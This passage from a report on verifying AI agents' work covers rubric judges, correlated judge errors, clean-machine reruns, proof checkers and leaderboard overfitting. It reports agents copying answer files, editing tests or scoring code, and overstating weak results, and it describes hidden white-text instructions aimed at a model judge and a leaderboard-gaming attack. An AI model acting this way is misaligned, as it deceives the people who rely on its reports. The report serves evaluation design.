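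Those figures pool patches from different tasks, so they may partly reflect the rubrics' ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Choosing among attempts at the same task is a stricter test. With 16 attempts per task, a randomly chosen patch passed the hidden tests 22.6% of the time, and the patch with the highest rubric score passed 40.6% of the time. A perfect choice would have passed 51.4% of the time, so the rubrics achieved a little over 60% of the possible gain. Choosing patches with tests that the same model had written gave 33.6%. Rubrics written without access to the repository were 4 points worse, probably because their criteria were vaguer. One such criterion required only that the patch target "code paths handling relational operators", whereas the agent that had explored the repository named the exact method to add.

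The rubrics also flagged patches that had passed the tests. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure containing a small inset plot. The patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size whenever the drawing information was missing. The tests passed, but the layout then ignored the inset, so the saved figure was wrong. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, which the tests didn't check.

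Some flags were less useful. On a sample of 100 tasks, the researchers examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. Of the criteria these patches failed, 54% pointed to a plausible problem, such as a missed root cause or edge case, while the other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise of little value. The matplotlib rubric also required the patch to set a particular attribute before a particular call, which a different correct fix might not do. Even the developers' own patches averaged only 0.82.

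The 54% figure needs some caution because GPT-5, the judge, also did the sorting. It had the developers' patch and the hidden tests for reference, but nobody reported a human check of its labels. The rubrics seem good enough for choosing among several patches or for showing a reviewer where to look, but rejecting every patch that scores below 0.7 would throw out a fair amount of correct work.

### How often judges agree with experts

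Agreement between a judge and an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts agree with each other. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, experts compared two or more finished pieces of work without knowing who had made them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Each comparison took an expert over an hour on average.

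Experts agree more often on specific criteria. Dücker and colleagues had two investment bankers independently judge each banking criterion, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82.

Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. The agents met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that marks every criterion as met would be right 66.3% of the time without finding any errors. Dücker and colleagues therefore use F1 for unmet criteria, which is zero for that judge. Their own judge, Gandalf, scored 0.864 using Gemini 3 Flash, while the strongest existing judge they compared it with scored 0.852 at five times the cost.

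If both bankers marked about a third of the criteria as unmet and disagreed on 7.9%, scoring one banker against the other would give an F1 of roughly 0.88. The best judges come close to that figure, though they were scored against the senior reviewer's labels, which should be more reliable than one banker's. The set also covers only one run of each of 24 tasks, by agents that newer models now outperform. Better agents may make mistakes that are harder for a judge to find.

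A model judge's measured agreement with experts can depend more on the choice of human reference than on the choice of judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of model judges in medicine, reports 66% to 96% agreement with experts across 13 studies. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

When the judge has good evidence, much of the remaining disagreement is about what the criterion means. Sauron and the human labels differed on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65. Only three of the disagreements were about the evidence. In 48, Sauron interpreted the criterion more strictly than the annotators did, often failing it over one clause when the annotators thought the work satisfied it overall. Some of these disagreements might disappear if the rubric's author split the criterion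 in two or explained how literally to take it.

Repeating a judgment tests whether the judge is consistent, not whether it is right. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times, and its grades agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.983. A judge that misread a criterion the same way every time would also get a high kappa. Judges can also be inconsistent. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

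### Why a second judge may add little

Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong work, and the evaluator passes work only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a wrong piece of work is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If they always make the same errors, the chance is 10%, the same as with one judge.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. If both judges have a false accept rate *f*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept wrong work is

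*f*<sup>2</sup> + *ρf*(1 − *f*)

Strong models' errors can be highly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each judge was 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

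With a correlation of 0.56, the two judges in the example would both accept about 6% of wrong work. The first section's main example used a single check with the same false accept rate as each of these judges, and 80% of the work it passed was right. Requiring work to pass two such checks would raise this share to 97% if their errors were independent, but only to about 87% if their verdicts had a correlation of 0.56 on both right and wrong work.

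Adding judges soon stops helping. The same researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges. The three judges above are worth 1.4 independent ones, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise that above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. This figure measures how precisely the panel estimates an average and doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

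Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar limit with nine older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the questions are ambiguous even to people, so not all the shared errors are clear mistakes.

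Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. By majority vote, a mixed panel of 11 judges was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage.

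Neither study measured errors on agents' work, so 0.56 may not hold for that work. The correlation could be higher if both judges receive a memo without its charts, since neither could check the charts for errors. A second judge is more useful if it has different evidence from the first, as the state and trajectory judges did in the study of harmful actions.

### Whether to publish the rubric

The arguments for publishing rubrics are fairness and reproducibility. An agent shouldn't lose points for missing a requirement it wasn't told about, as happens when software tests depend on hidden function names. Publication also lets outsiders rerun the grading and find bad criteria. Lau and colleagues released their tasks, rubrics and judge for this reason. Dücker and colleagues published their banking labels but kept their personal-assistant dataset private, and they acknowledge that nobody else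 can reproduce the results based on it.

Rubric scores can mislead because people and agents can aim for the listed qualities rather than for a good report. Suppose a good report needs 40 qualities, and the rubric covers a representative 20 of them. An agent that achieves 60% of all 40 would score about 60% if the rubric were hidden. If its developer sees the rubric and concentrates on the listed qualities, the agent might achieve all 20 of those but only four of the others. Its score would rise to 100%, but the report would still have only 24 of the 40 qualities, the same 60% as before. Training the agent against the rubric could cause the same shift even if no developer read it.

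Hiding the rubric and expected answers from an agent doesn't fix a weak rubric, and the agent can sometimes find them anyway. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that found the expected answer file for two financial risk reports and copied the text word for word, and both reports passed. They recommend asking separately whether the rubric can be gamed and whether the agent cheated, because an agent can exploit a loose criterion without seeing it.

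The two sides are partly arguing about different information. To be fair, a benchmark has to give the agent the user's requirements, which can go in the task description. It doesn't have to disclose the expected values or the exact wording of every criterion. A benchmark could publish complete rubrics for some tasks and base the scores that matter on other tasks, whose rubrics stay private but can be inspected by outside experts. Readers would have to trust those experts, and a private rubric would still need replacing if it leaked. The bankers' rubrics are fully public, so a high score from an agent developed after their release is harder to interpret than the scores of the nine models tested before then.

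## How far files, results and proofs returned by an agent can be trusted

The recipient of an agent's work often has only what the agent returned, and may have no record of the run or access to the machine where it worked. The kind of artifact she receives determines what she can verify without relying on the agent's claims.

### Four kinds of artifact

| What the agent returns | What the recipient can do | What she still has to trust |
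|---|---|---|
| A solution to given equations, or a formal proof | Check the content directly | That the equations or the formal statement express her question |
| Code, a data analysis or a trained model | Run it again | That the test data resembles real use and did not shape the result |
| A measurement or an interview | Examine the record of how it came about | That the record is complete and genuine |
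| A statement that the work is done | Nothing, without other evidence | The agent |

If an agent returns *x* = 7 as a solution of *x*<sup>2</sup> − 5*x* = 14, anyone can check it by substitution, however the agent found it. The same holds for much harder results. Ding and colleagues note that AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, accepts only algebraically valid answers. A recipient can confirm such an answer by multiplying it out. But such a check covers only the question asked, so substituting 7 doesn't reveal that −2 is also a solution.

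An interview cannot be rerun like a script, which should give the same answer each time, so the recipient depends on the record of the interview. Laboratory results have a similar problem. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds, but Ding and colleagues describe later scrutiny of how it had identified the materials in its samples. Computation on the reported list of compounds could not have settled whether those identifications were correct.

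The same result can belong in different rows, depending on what the recipient gets. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Experts can check a written proof, but OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Everyone else received only a bare report of the result.

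Whoever assigns a task can often make the result easier to check by asking for different files. A chart is hard to verify on its own, but if the agent also returns the data and the script that produced the chart, the recipient can re-run the script.

### Re-running the work on a clean machine

Suppose an agent trains a model to send customer complaints to the right department, and reports 94% accuracy on 1,000 test complaints. The recipient can check this in six steps:

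1. Freeze the submission by copying it and recording a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes when the contents do. This rules out unnoticed edits later on. Any fault already in the files remains.
2. Move only the files that the agent declared as part of the work. The program can then no longer read saved predictions or test answers left elsewhere in the agent's workspace. Answers hidden inside a declared file still come along.
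3. Rebuild the program in a fresh environment, with only the listed software and no internet access. This rules out altered libraries, forgotten dependencies and help from a program still running on the agent's machine. Mistakes in the submitted code survive.
4. Restore the original tests. This undoes any changes the agent made to them, but tests that were weak to begin with are still weak.
5. Run hidden tests. A program that memorised the visible answers should fail here. Faults that neither set of tests triggers survive.
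6. Recompute the reported numbers from the model's individual predictions. This catches an invented or miscopied score, but not a correct score that gives too favourable an impression.

The last problem arises if the agent tried 200 versions of the model on the test complaints and returned the one that scored highest. Re-running the model on those complaints still gives 94%, because the files already contain the selected version. Testing it on new complaints would give a fairer estimate. Rebuilding the model from a short written description can also expose some of this tuning, because a short description has little room for details of the test data.

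The third step is stronger if the recipient can retrain the model. Otherwise, she knows how the submitted model performs but not whether the declared data and code produced it. Retraining rarely gives exactly the same accuracy, since training usually involves random choices. She needs several runs with different random seeds to tell whether a result of 93% is ordinary variation or a sign that something is missing.

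### When the submission interferes with the check

Some submissions can change the check itself. If the grading program reads the final score from a file, a submission that can write to that file can change the score to full marks. Another might edit the tests. A submission might also include a message for a model judge, such as a line of white text in a report stating that the work meets every criterion. A person looking at the page wouldn't see the line, but a judge that receives the extracted text would.

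NIST cites METR's observation that models modified tests or scoring code, often successfully, or obtained the answer used to check their work. It also describes "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built to measure cheating. These tasks have no legitimate solution, so a model can pass only by taking a shortcut. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Because the tasks can't be solved honestly, these rates don't show how often agents cheat on ordinary work.

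Restoring the original test files doesn't always prevent tampering, because a submission that runs in the same process as the tests may be able to change how the test program compares or reports results. A safer design runs the submission separately, sends it inputs from outside, and computes the score somewhere the submission can't write to. When a model judges the work, comparing the extracted text with the visible page can expose hidden instructions. A plausible false sentence in the visible text is harder to catch, because the judge needs independent evidence to reject it.

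*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, uses a design of this kind. An agent gets access to a running application and must write a program that behaves the same way. It submits source code, which the evaluators build and launch on a fresh copy of the platform. A submission that fails to build or launch scores zero. The evaluators then operate the submitted program from outside and check its responses against a fixed set of hidden tests. Every test must pass on the original application and be approved by human reviewers before it enters the set.

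These precautions don't show where a submission's responses come from. A submission that contained a copy of the original application would pass the hidden tests even though the agent had rebuilt nothing. One that displayed saved screens could pass some appearance tests, and it could also replay stored answers to inputs the agent had already tried. The framework withholds the original's implementation where the platform permits, which makes direct copying harder. Tests that enter new data and check the computed result can catch stored screens and answers, but not a working copy.

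A high score on appearance can mislead even when the agent is honest. In the benchmark, agents reproduced the fixed parts of an interface more reliably than its interactions and calculations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of the ten models, 58.1%, but its applications passed all the programmatic tests on only seven of the 250 tasks (2.8%). Those tests check text, settings and the results of actions.

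### Tests that agents run on their own work

Agents usually test their work before handing it over, and a recipient may want to count those tests as evidence. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such tests are. They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, where agents work by typing commands. Model judges then identified when the agent in each run first had a complete solution, and recorded whether its next checks exposed an error.

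To find out whether that first solution was right, the researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests there. This worked for 98% of the runs they tried to replay.

The agents checked 99.5% of their first complete solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. However, the checks detected only 61% of the wrong solutions, and a solution that passed was right only 52% of the time.

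A pass still carried some information, because only 32% of the first solutions were right. The checks passed about 90% of right solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, so a pass multiplied the odds that a solution was right by about 2.3. A pass from the example check in the first section multiplied them by 9.5.

The models differed considerably, as these four show:

| Model | First solutions that were right | Wrong ones caught | Passing ones that were right | Caught errors repaired |
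|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 caught a smaller share of its own wrong solutions than the small Qwen model did, perhaps because its mistakes were less obvious. The solutions it passed were still more likely to be correct, because more of its solutions were correct to begin with. A recipient who ranked the two agents by the share of their own mistakes they caught would wrongly trust the Qwen model's passes more.

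With checking, the average share of correct solutions rose from 32% to 57% by the end of the runs. Luo and colleagues also trained three small models on examples in which the small model wrote a solution and a stronger model checked and repaired it. This training raised the small models' success rates by 10 to 17 percentage points.

The exact figures depend on whether model judges correctly located the first solution. On 20 runs with human-reviewed labels, each judge got the full set of labels right 77% to 87% of the time. All ten models ran in the same simple agent program, and they might check more or less often in another.

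In one TerminalBench task, an agent's own check can be as good as anyone else's. The agent has to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* for all natural numbers, using Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The model GLM-5.2's first attempt didn't compile. Coq's error message identified the faulty line, and the second attempt compiled. A recipient who runs Coq on the same file gets the same result, so she doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

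### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is the proof checker most used for recent AI mathematics. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. A recipient can therefore trust a proof she can't follow, as long as she checks that it uses no unexpected assumptions or placeholders for missing parts, which Lean can list for her. She also has to read the theorem's statement, because the kernel only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be the theorem she wanted.

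For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Moving *c*<sup>*n*</sup> to the other side gives what looks like the same claim:

*a*<sup>*n*</sup> − *c*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ 0

In ordinary arithmetic, the two claims are equivalent. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so a subtraction that would go below zero returns zero. The left side is therefore at least *b*<sup>*n*</sup>, which is positive, and the Lean claim has a very short proof. It holds even for *n* = 2, where the intended claim is false because 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup> = 5<sup>2</sup>. Lean would compute 9 − 25 + 16 as 0 + 16. Lean would be correct to accept the proof, but the proof would not establish Fermat's theorem.

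In one real case, the mismatch was instead between the formal proof and the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Its model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

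*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, then compared the paper with the Lean code. It found that one lemma in the paper claims a stronger estimate than the corresponding code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem could therefore be formally proved even if the paper's argument has a gap, but a gap would matter to mathematicians who read the paper to learn the method.

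A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is new. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a Lean proof of each result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. Earlier that year, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

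OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A proof checker is good at catching sign errors, because they usually make a later step invalid, but it does not check citations.

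Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal OpenAI audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, but that is not an error rate, since outsiders had had only a day to read the manuscripts.

The outside assessments reported since then cover small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

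OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The number of failed attempts on other problems doesn't affect how far a theorem with a sound Lean proof can be trusted, but it can matter a lot for an unformalized proof. Suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 5% of the rest. It then has 400 right proofs and 180 wrong ones, so almost a third of its convincing proofs are wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

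Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. That would have given reviewers a more reliable starting point, though someone would still have had to compare each formal statement with the claim in the paper.

### What a signed record establishes

The recipient of measurements or interviews depends on a record of where they came from, and a digital signature makes that record harder to forge. For instance, a laboratory balance could hash each reading together with its time and sample number, then sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

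A signed reading can still be wrong, because the balance may be badly calibrated or the agent may have put the wrong sample on it. The agent could also take ten readings and hand over only the most convenient one, with a valid signature. If the balance numbers its readings in order, the recipient can notice that nine are missing, but she still has to ask for them and find out why the agent left them out.

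A system outside the agent's control, such as the instrument or the recording service, has to create the record and sign it. If the agent can use the key to sign any record, the signature shows only that the record came from the agent, which the recipient already knew.

Detailed records can be useful even without signatures. Ding and colleagues describe the Robot Scientist, a programme that began automating yeast experiments about two decades ago. Its systems logged their hypotheses and the origin of their results in machine-readable form, so other researchers could trace each claim to the experiments behind it.

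### When only an expert can judge

A research paper can come with working code, correct numbers and complete records, and still reach a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, one question per agent, and asked the papers' original authors to review each result as a conference submission. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing credits and web access, but they couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public.

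The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had proposed directions close to those in the original papers, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets that they had hand-picked or generated. The agents then presented these weak negative results as real findings. A clean rerun would have reproduced the numbers without showing that the datasets were too small to answer the question.

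AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems, so a lack of criticism doesn't fully explain them. The agents asked for reviews of their drafts through dozens of revisions and never received an acceptance. They responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The researchers who judged the two papers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program and saw nearly all the same failures. They invite other experts to judge the work, but they have withheld one of the agent's papers because the original paper on the same question isn't public yet.

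Blind peer review would avoid the authors' possible bias, but its decisions may be inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. A developer can also submit many poor papers and report only those accepted.

Ding and colleagues rank human judgment below formal proofs, software tests and physical measurements as evidence. But those stronger checks may cover only parts of the work on an open-ended research question. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original researchers could judge the whole argument because they had spent months on the same question. Such expertise is scarce and each review can take days, so the study was limited to two papers.

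## How repeated scoring leaks information about the test set

Choosing among versions by their test scores, as with the 200 complaint-sorting models, tends to make the winning score too high. Each score reveals something about the particular test items, and every choice based on a score carries that information into the next version. The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis.

### Why the first score is fair and the next one may not be

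Suppose a developer finishes an agent whose true success rate is 70%, then tests it on 100 new items drawn at random. Its score will typically be 4 or 5 points off because some draws are easier for the agent than others, but these errors average out to zero over many draws. The score is unbiased because the developer finished the agent before drawing the items.

Now suppose the agent scores 74%. The developer would have abandoned it at 66%, but at 74% she keeps it and makes a small change. The new version handles most items as the old one did, so it inherits most of the good luck. Its score on the same 100 items will be too high on average, even though she never looked at the items. A fresh set of 100 items would give an unbiased score again.

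Her second request is an adaptive query, a request to score work that depends on earlier scores. The resulting error is the held-out gap, which is the score on material used during development minus the score on untouched material.

### How fast the error grows

Many queries do little harm if the developer fixes them all in advance. For one fixed version and *n* independent items, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score is wrong by more than *ε* with probability at most 2e<sup>−2*nε*²</sup>. For *k* fixed versions, the chance that any score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small failure probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives a margin that holds for all *k* scores at once:

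*ε* = √(ln(2*k*/*δ*)/(2*n*))

The error therefore grows very slowly with the number of versions *k*, roughly as √(log *k*/*n*), where *n* is the number of test items. A test needs about 2,050 items for 95% confidence that one score is within 3 points of its true value, and about 5,400 for the same confidence that the scores of 400 fixed versions all are.

The calculation fails for adaptive queries because it treats each version as independent of the items. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) notes that if the evaluator simply reports the average score each time, the number of items may have to grow in proportion to the number of queries. The error can then be on the order of √(*k*/*n*). Using new items for every query avoids this, but 400 queries with 5,400 items each would require more than two million items.

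### From 400 random guesses to 69%

A developer can reach the faster rate without any skill at the task. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no items with hidden answers, and a leaderboard reports each submission's score.

1. The developer submits 400 lists of answers, each made by tossing a coin for every item. Most score between 47% and 53%, and the best scores about 55%.
2. She takes every list that scored below 50% and flips all its answers, so that a score of 48% becomes 52%. The lists now average about 51.3%.
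3. For each item, she takes a majority vote of the 400 lists and submits the result. It scores about 69%.

The vote works because it adds up 400 small advantages. On a given item, about 205 of the 400 lists match the hidden answer on average, compared with 200 by chance. The count varies by about 10 from item to item, so the average lead is half a standard deviation. A normally distributed count with that lead exceeds 200, making the majority vote correct, about 69% of the time.

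On new items, the developer has only fresh coin tosses, and the old scores don't help her decide which ones to flip. Her accuracy stays at 50%, so the held-out gap is 19 points. These are the expected scores for other numbers of submissions:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote after flipping | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
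| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 56% | 94% | 50% |

The second column grows roughly as √(log *k*/*n*) because the developer only picks the best-scoring of the lists she made in advance. When the vote's excess over 50% is small, it is about 0.32√(*k*/*n*). Only the last submission is adaptive, so a single round of adaptation is enough to inflate the score this much.

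*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) tested an attack of this kind on the scoring system of Kaggle, which hosts prediction competitions, and found that the scores quickly became less accurate as submissions increased. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, rounds its scores somewhat, and ranks the final entries on a separate private set.

The same thing can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), by the same team as the 2014 paper, reports an experiment on data with 10,000 random attributes and labels unrelated to them. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training set and the holdout, which looks like a sensible precaution. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both sets, although its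 true accuracy was 50%.

### Counting what the feedback could have said

A more general bound covers adaptive queries by counting the possible outcomes of the feedback. Before the first query, imagine every sequence of replies the developer could receive. Each sequence would lead her to some final version, so there is a list of possible final versions that nobody needed the test items to write. If *M* is the set of possible sequences and |*M*| is their number, the calculation for fixed versions applies to the whole list. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the score of whichever version she ends up with is within

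√(ln(2|*M*|/*δ*)/(2*n*))

of its true value. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use the bound in this form and trace it to the work of Dwork and colleagues. It is called a description-length bound because the logarithm of |*M*| measures how long a message must be to identify one outcome. In other words, the number of different outcomes that the feedback could have produced limits the error. It doesn't matter how clever the developer is or how many versions she considered privately.

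In the coin-toss example, the developer only needed to know whether each list scored above or below 50%. There are 2<sup>400</sup> possible sequences of 400 such replies, for which the bound allows an error of up to 37 points at 95% confidence. The actual error was 19 points. If the leaderboard gives exact scores, each reply can be any of 1,001 values and the bound exceeds 100 points, so it places no limit on the error.

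### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult a holdout many times. It needs a training set, which she can examine freely, and a holdout that only the algorithm can read. For each query, it does the following:

1. It computes the score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added random noise.
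3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout score with more noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any individual's data. Replacing one holdout item barely changes the probability of any reply, so the analyst can't tailor her work to particular items. The number of queries the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them overfit the training set.

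In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points. It also let the analyst find a good classifier when the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative. However, they used less noise than their proof requires. Under the theorem's constants, keeping 50 answers within 5 points with a budget of 7 and 95% confidence would require about 36 million items. The researchers did not intend those constants for direct use, so in practice the method relies partly on experiments.

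### The Ladder leaderboard

A competition doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. Blum and Hardt used this to design a simpler algorithm, the Ladder:

1. The leaderboard privately scores each new submission on the holdout.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, such as 1 point, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
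3. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

Almost all of the 400 random lists would get the same reply under this rule, so the developer would not learn which ones to flip. With a 1-point step, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the developer makes. This limit keeps the number of possible feedback sequences small enough for the counting argument, and Blum and Hardt proved that the error grows no faster than about (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>.

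This guarantee requires a large test set because its error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of items, *n*. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an error of 1 point requires about a million items, which is more than most competitions have. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced the error to about 1/*n*<sup>0.4</sup> by adding noise to the comparisons and the published scores. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 1 point then requires 100,000 items, compared with 10,000 for queries fixed in advance.

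The Ladder still leaks information every time it publishes an improvement. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attacker with unlimited submissions who tracks which input variable caused each jump in the published score. In its experiment, all ten variables selected this way matched the scrambled answers only by chance. This is consistent with the proof, because with 400 submissions and only 1,000 items, the formula gives an error of more than 20 points even without its constant factors. The protection also fails if someone can open a new account for every submission, since each account starts with no previous best score.

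### The one-bit Ladder

Bertran and colleagues restrict the reply further. Their version reports only whether a submission improved on the best so far, and it stops after a fixed number of queries or improvements.

Without the limit on improvements, a developer could learn every answer in 1,001 submissions. She could submit random answers to the 1,000 yes/no items, then change one answer at a time, keeping each change that gets the reply "improved" and undoing the rest. With a limit of seven improvements, including the first submission, she would learn only six corrections before the leaderboard closed.

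Suppose there are 5,000 items and the developer can make 50 queries with at most seven improvements. The first query always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier score. By the *j*th improvement, the other *j* − 1 could have happened at any of 49 positions, so the number of possible histories is the number of ways to choose those positions:

| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin of error |
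|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

With 95% confidence, the margins hold for all seven improvements at once. The first margin is wider than the 1.9 points for a single score because the 5% failure probability covers all seven.

If a developer only wants one version that clears a fixed threshold, every failure can get the same reply. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes telling a scientist only whether each hypothesis passed, and stopping once a few have passed. Until one passes, she learns nothing she couldn't have learned by assuming that each hypothesis would fail. The number of failed attempts can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout before a false hypothesis is likely to pass. Reporting how close each attempt came would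 remove this protection.

### What the guarantees assume

The proofs generally assume that test items are independent random draws from the population of interest. Agent benchmarks often take many tasks from the same few projects or websites, so 500 tasks can carry less information than 500 independent items. The evaluator also has to set the limits on queries and improvements before the first query, because choosing them after seeing the results makes the count of possible histories wrong.

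The counting argument also applies only if the permitted feedback is the only way information about the test reaches the work. Adding noise to leaderboard scores, for example, cannot protect answers that a model has already memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have not yet had further training as assistants, on 20 benchmarks. Some reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Removing credit for those items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

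Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only sampling error, meaning that the score on these items is close to the score on many more items of the same kind. If every test of the expense script uses receipts in euros, a script that fails only on other currencies will still pass on a perfectly protected holdout of 5,000 euro receipts.

### Why reused benchmarks have held up

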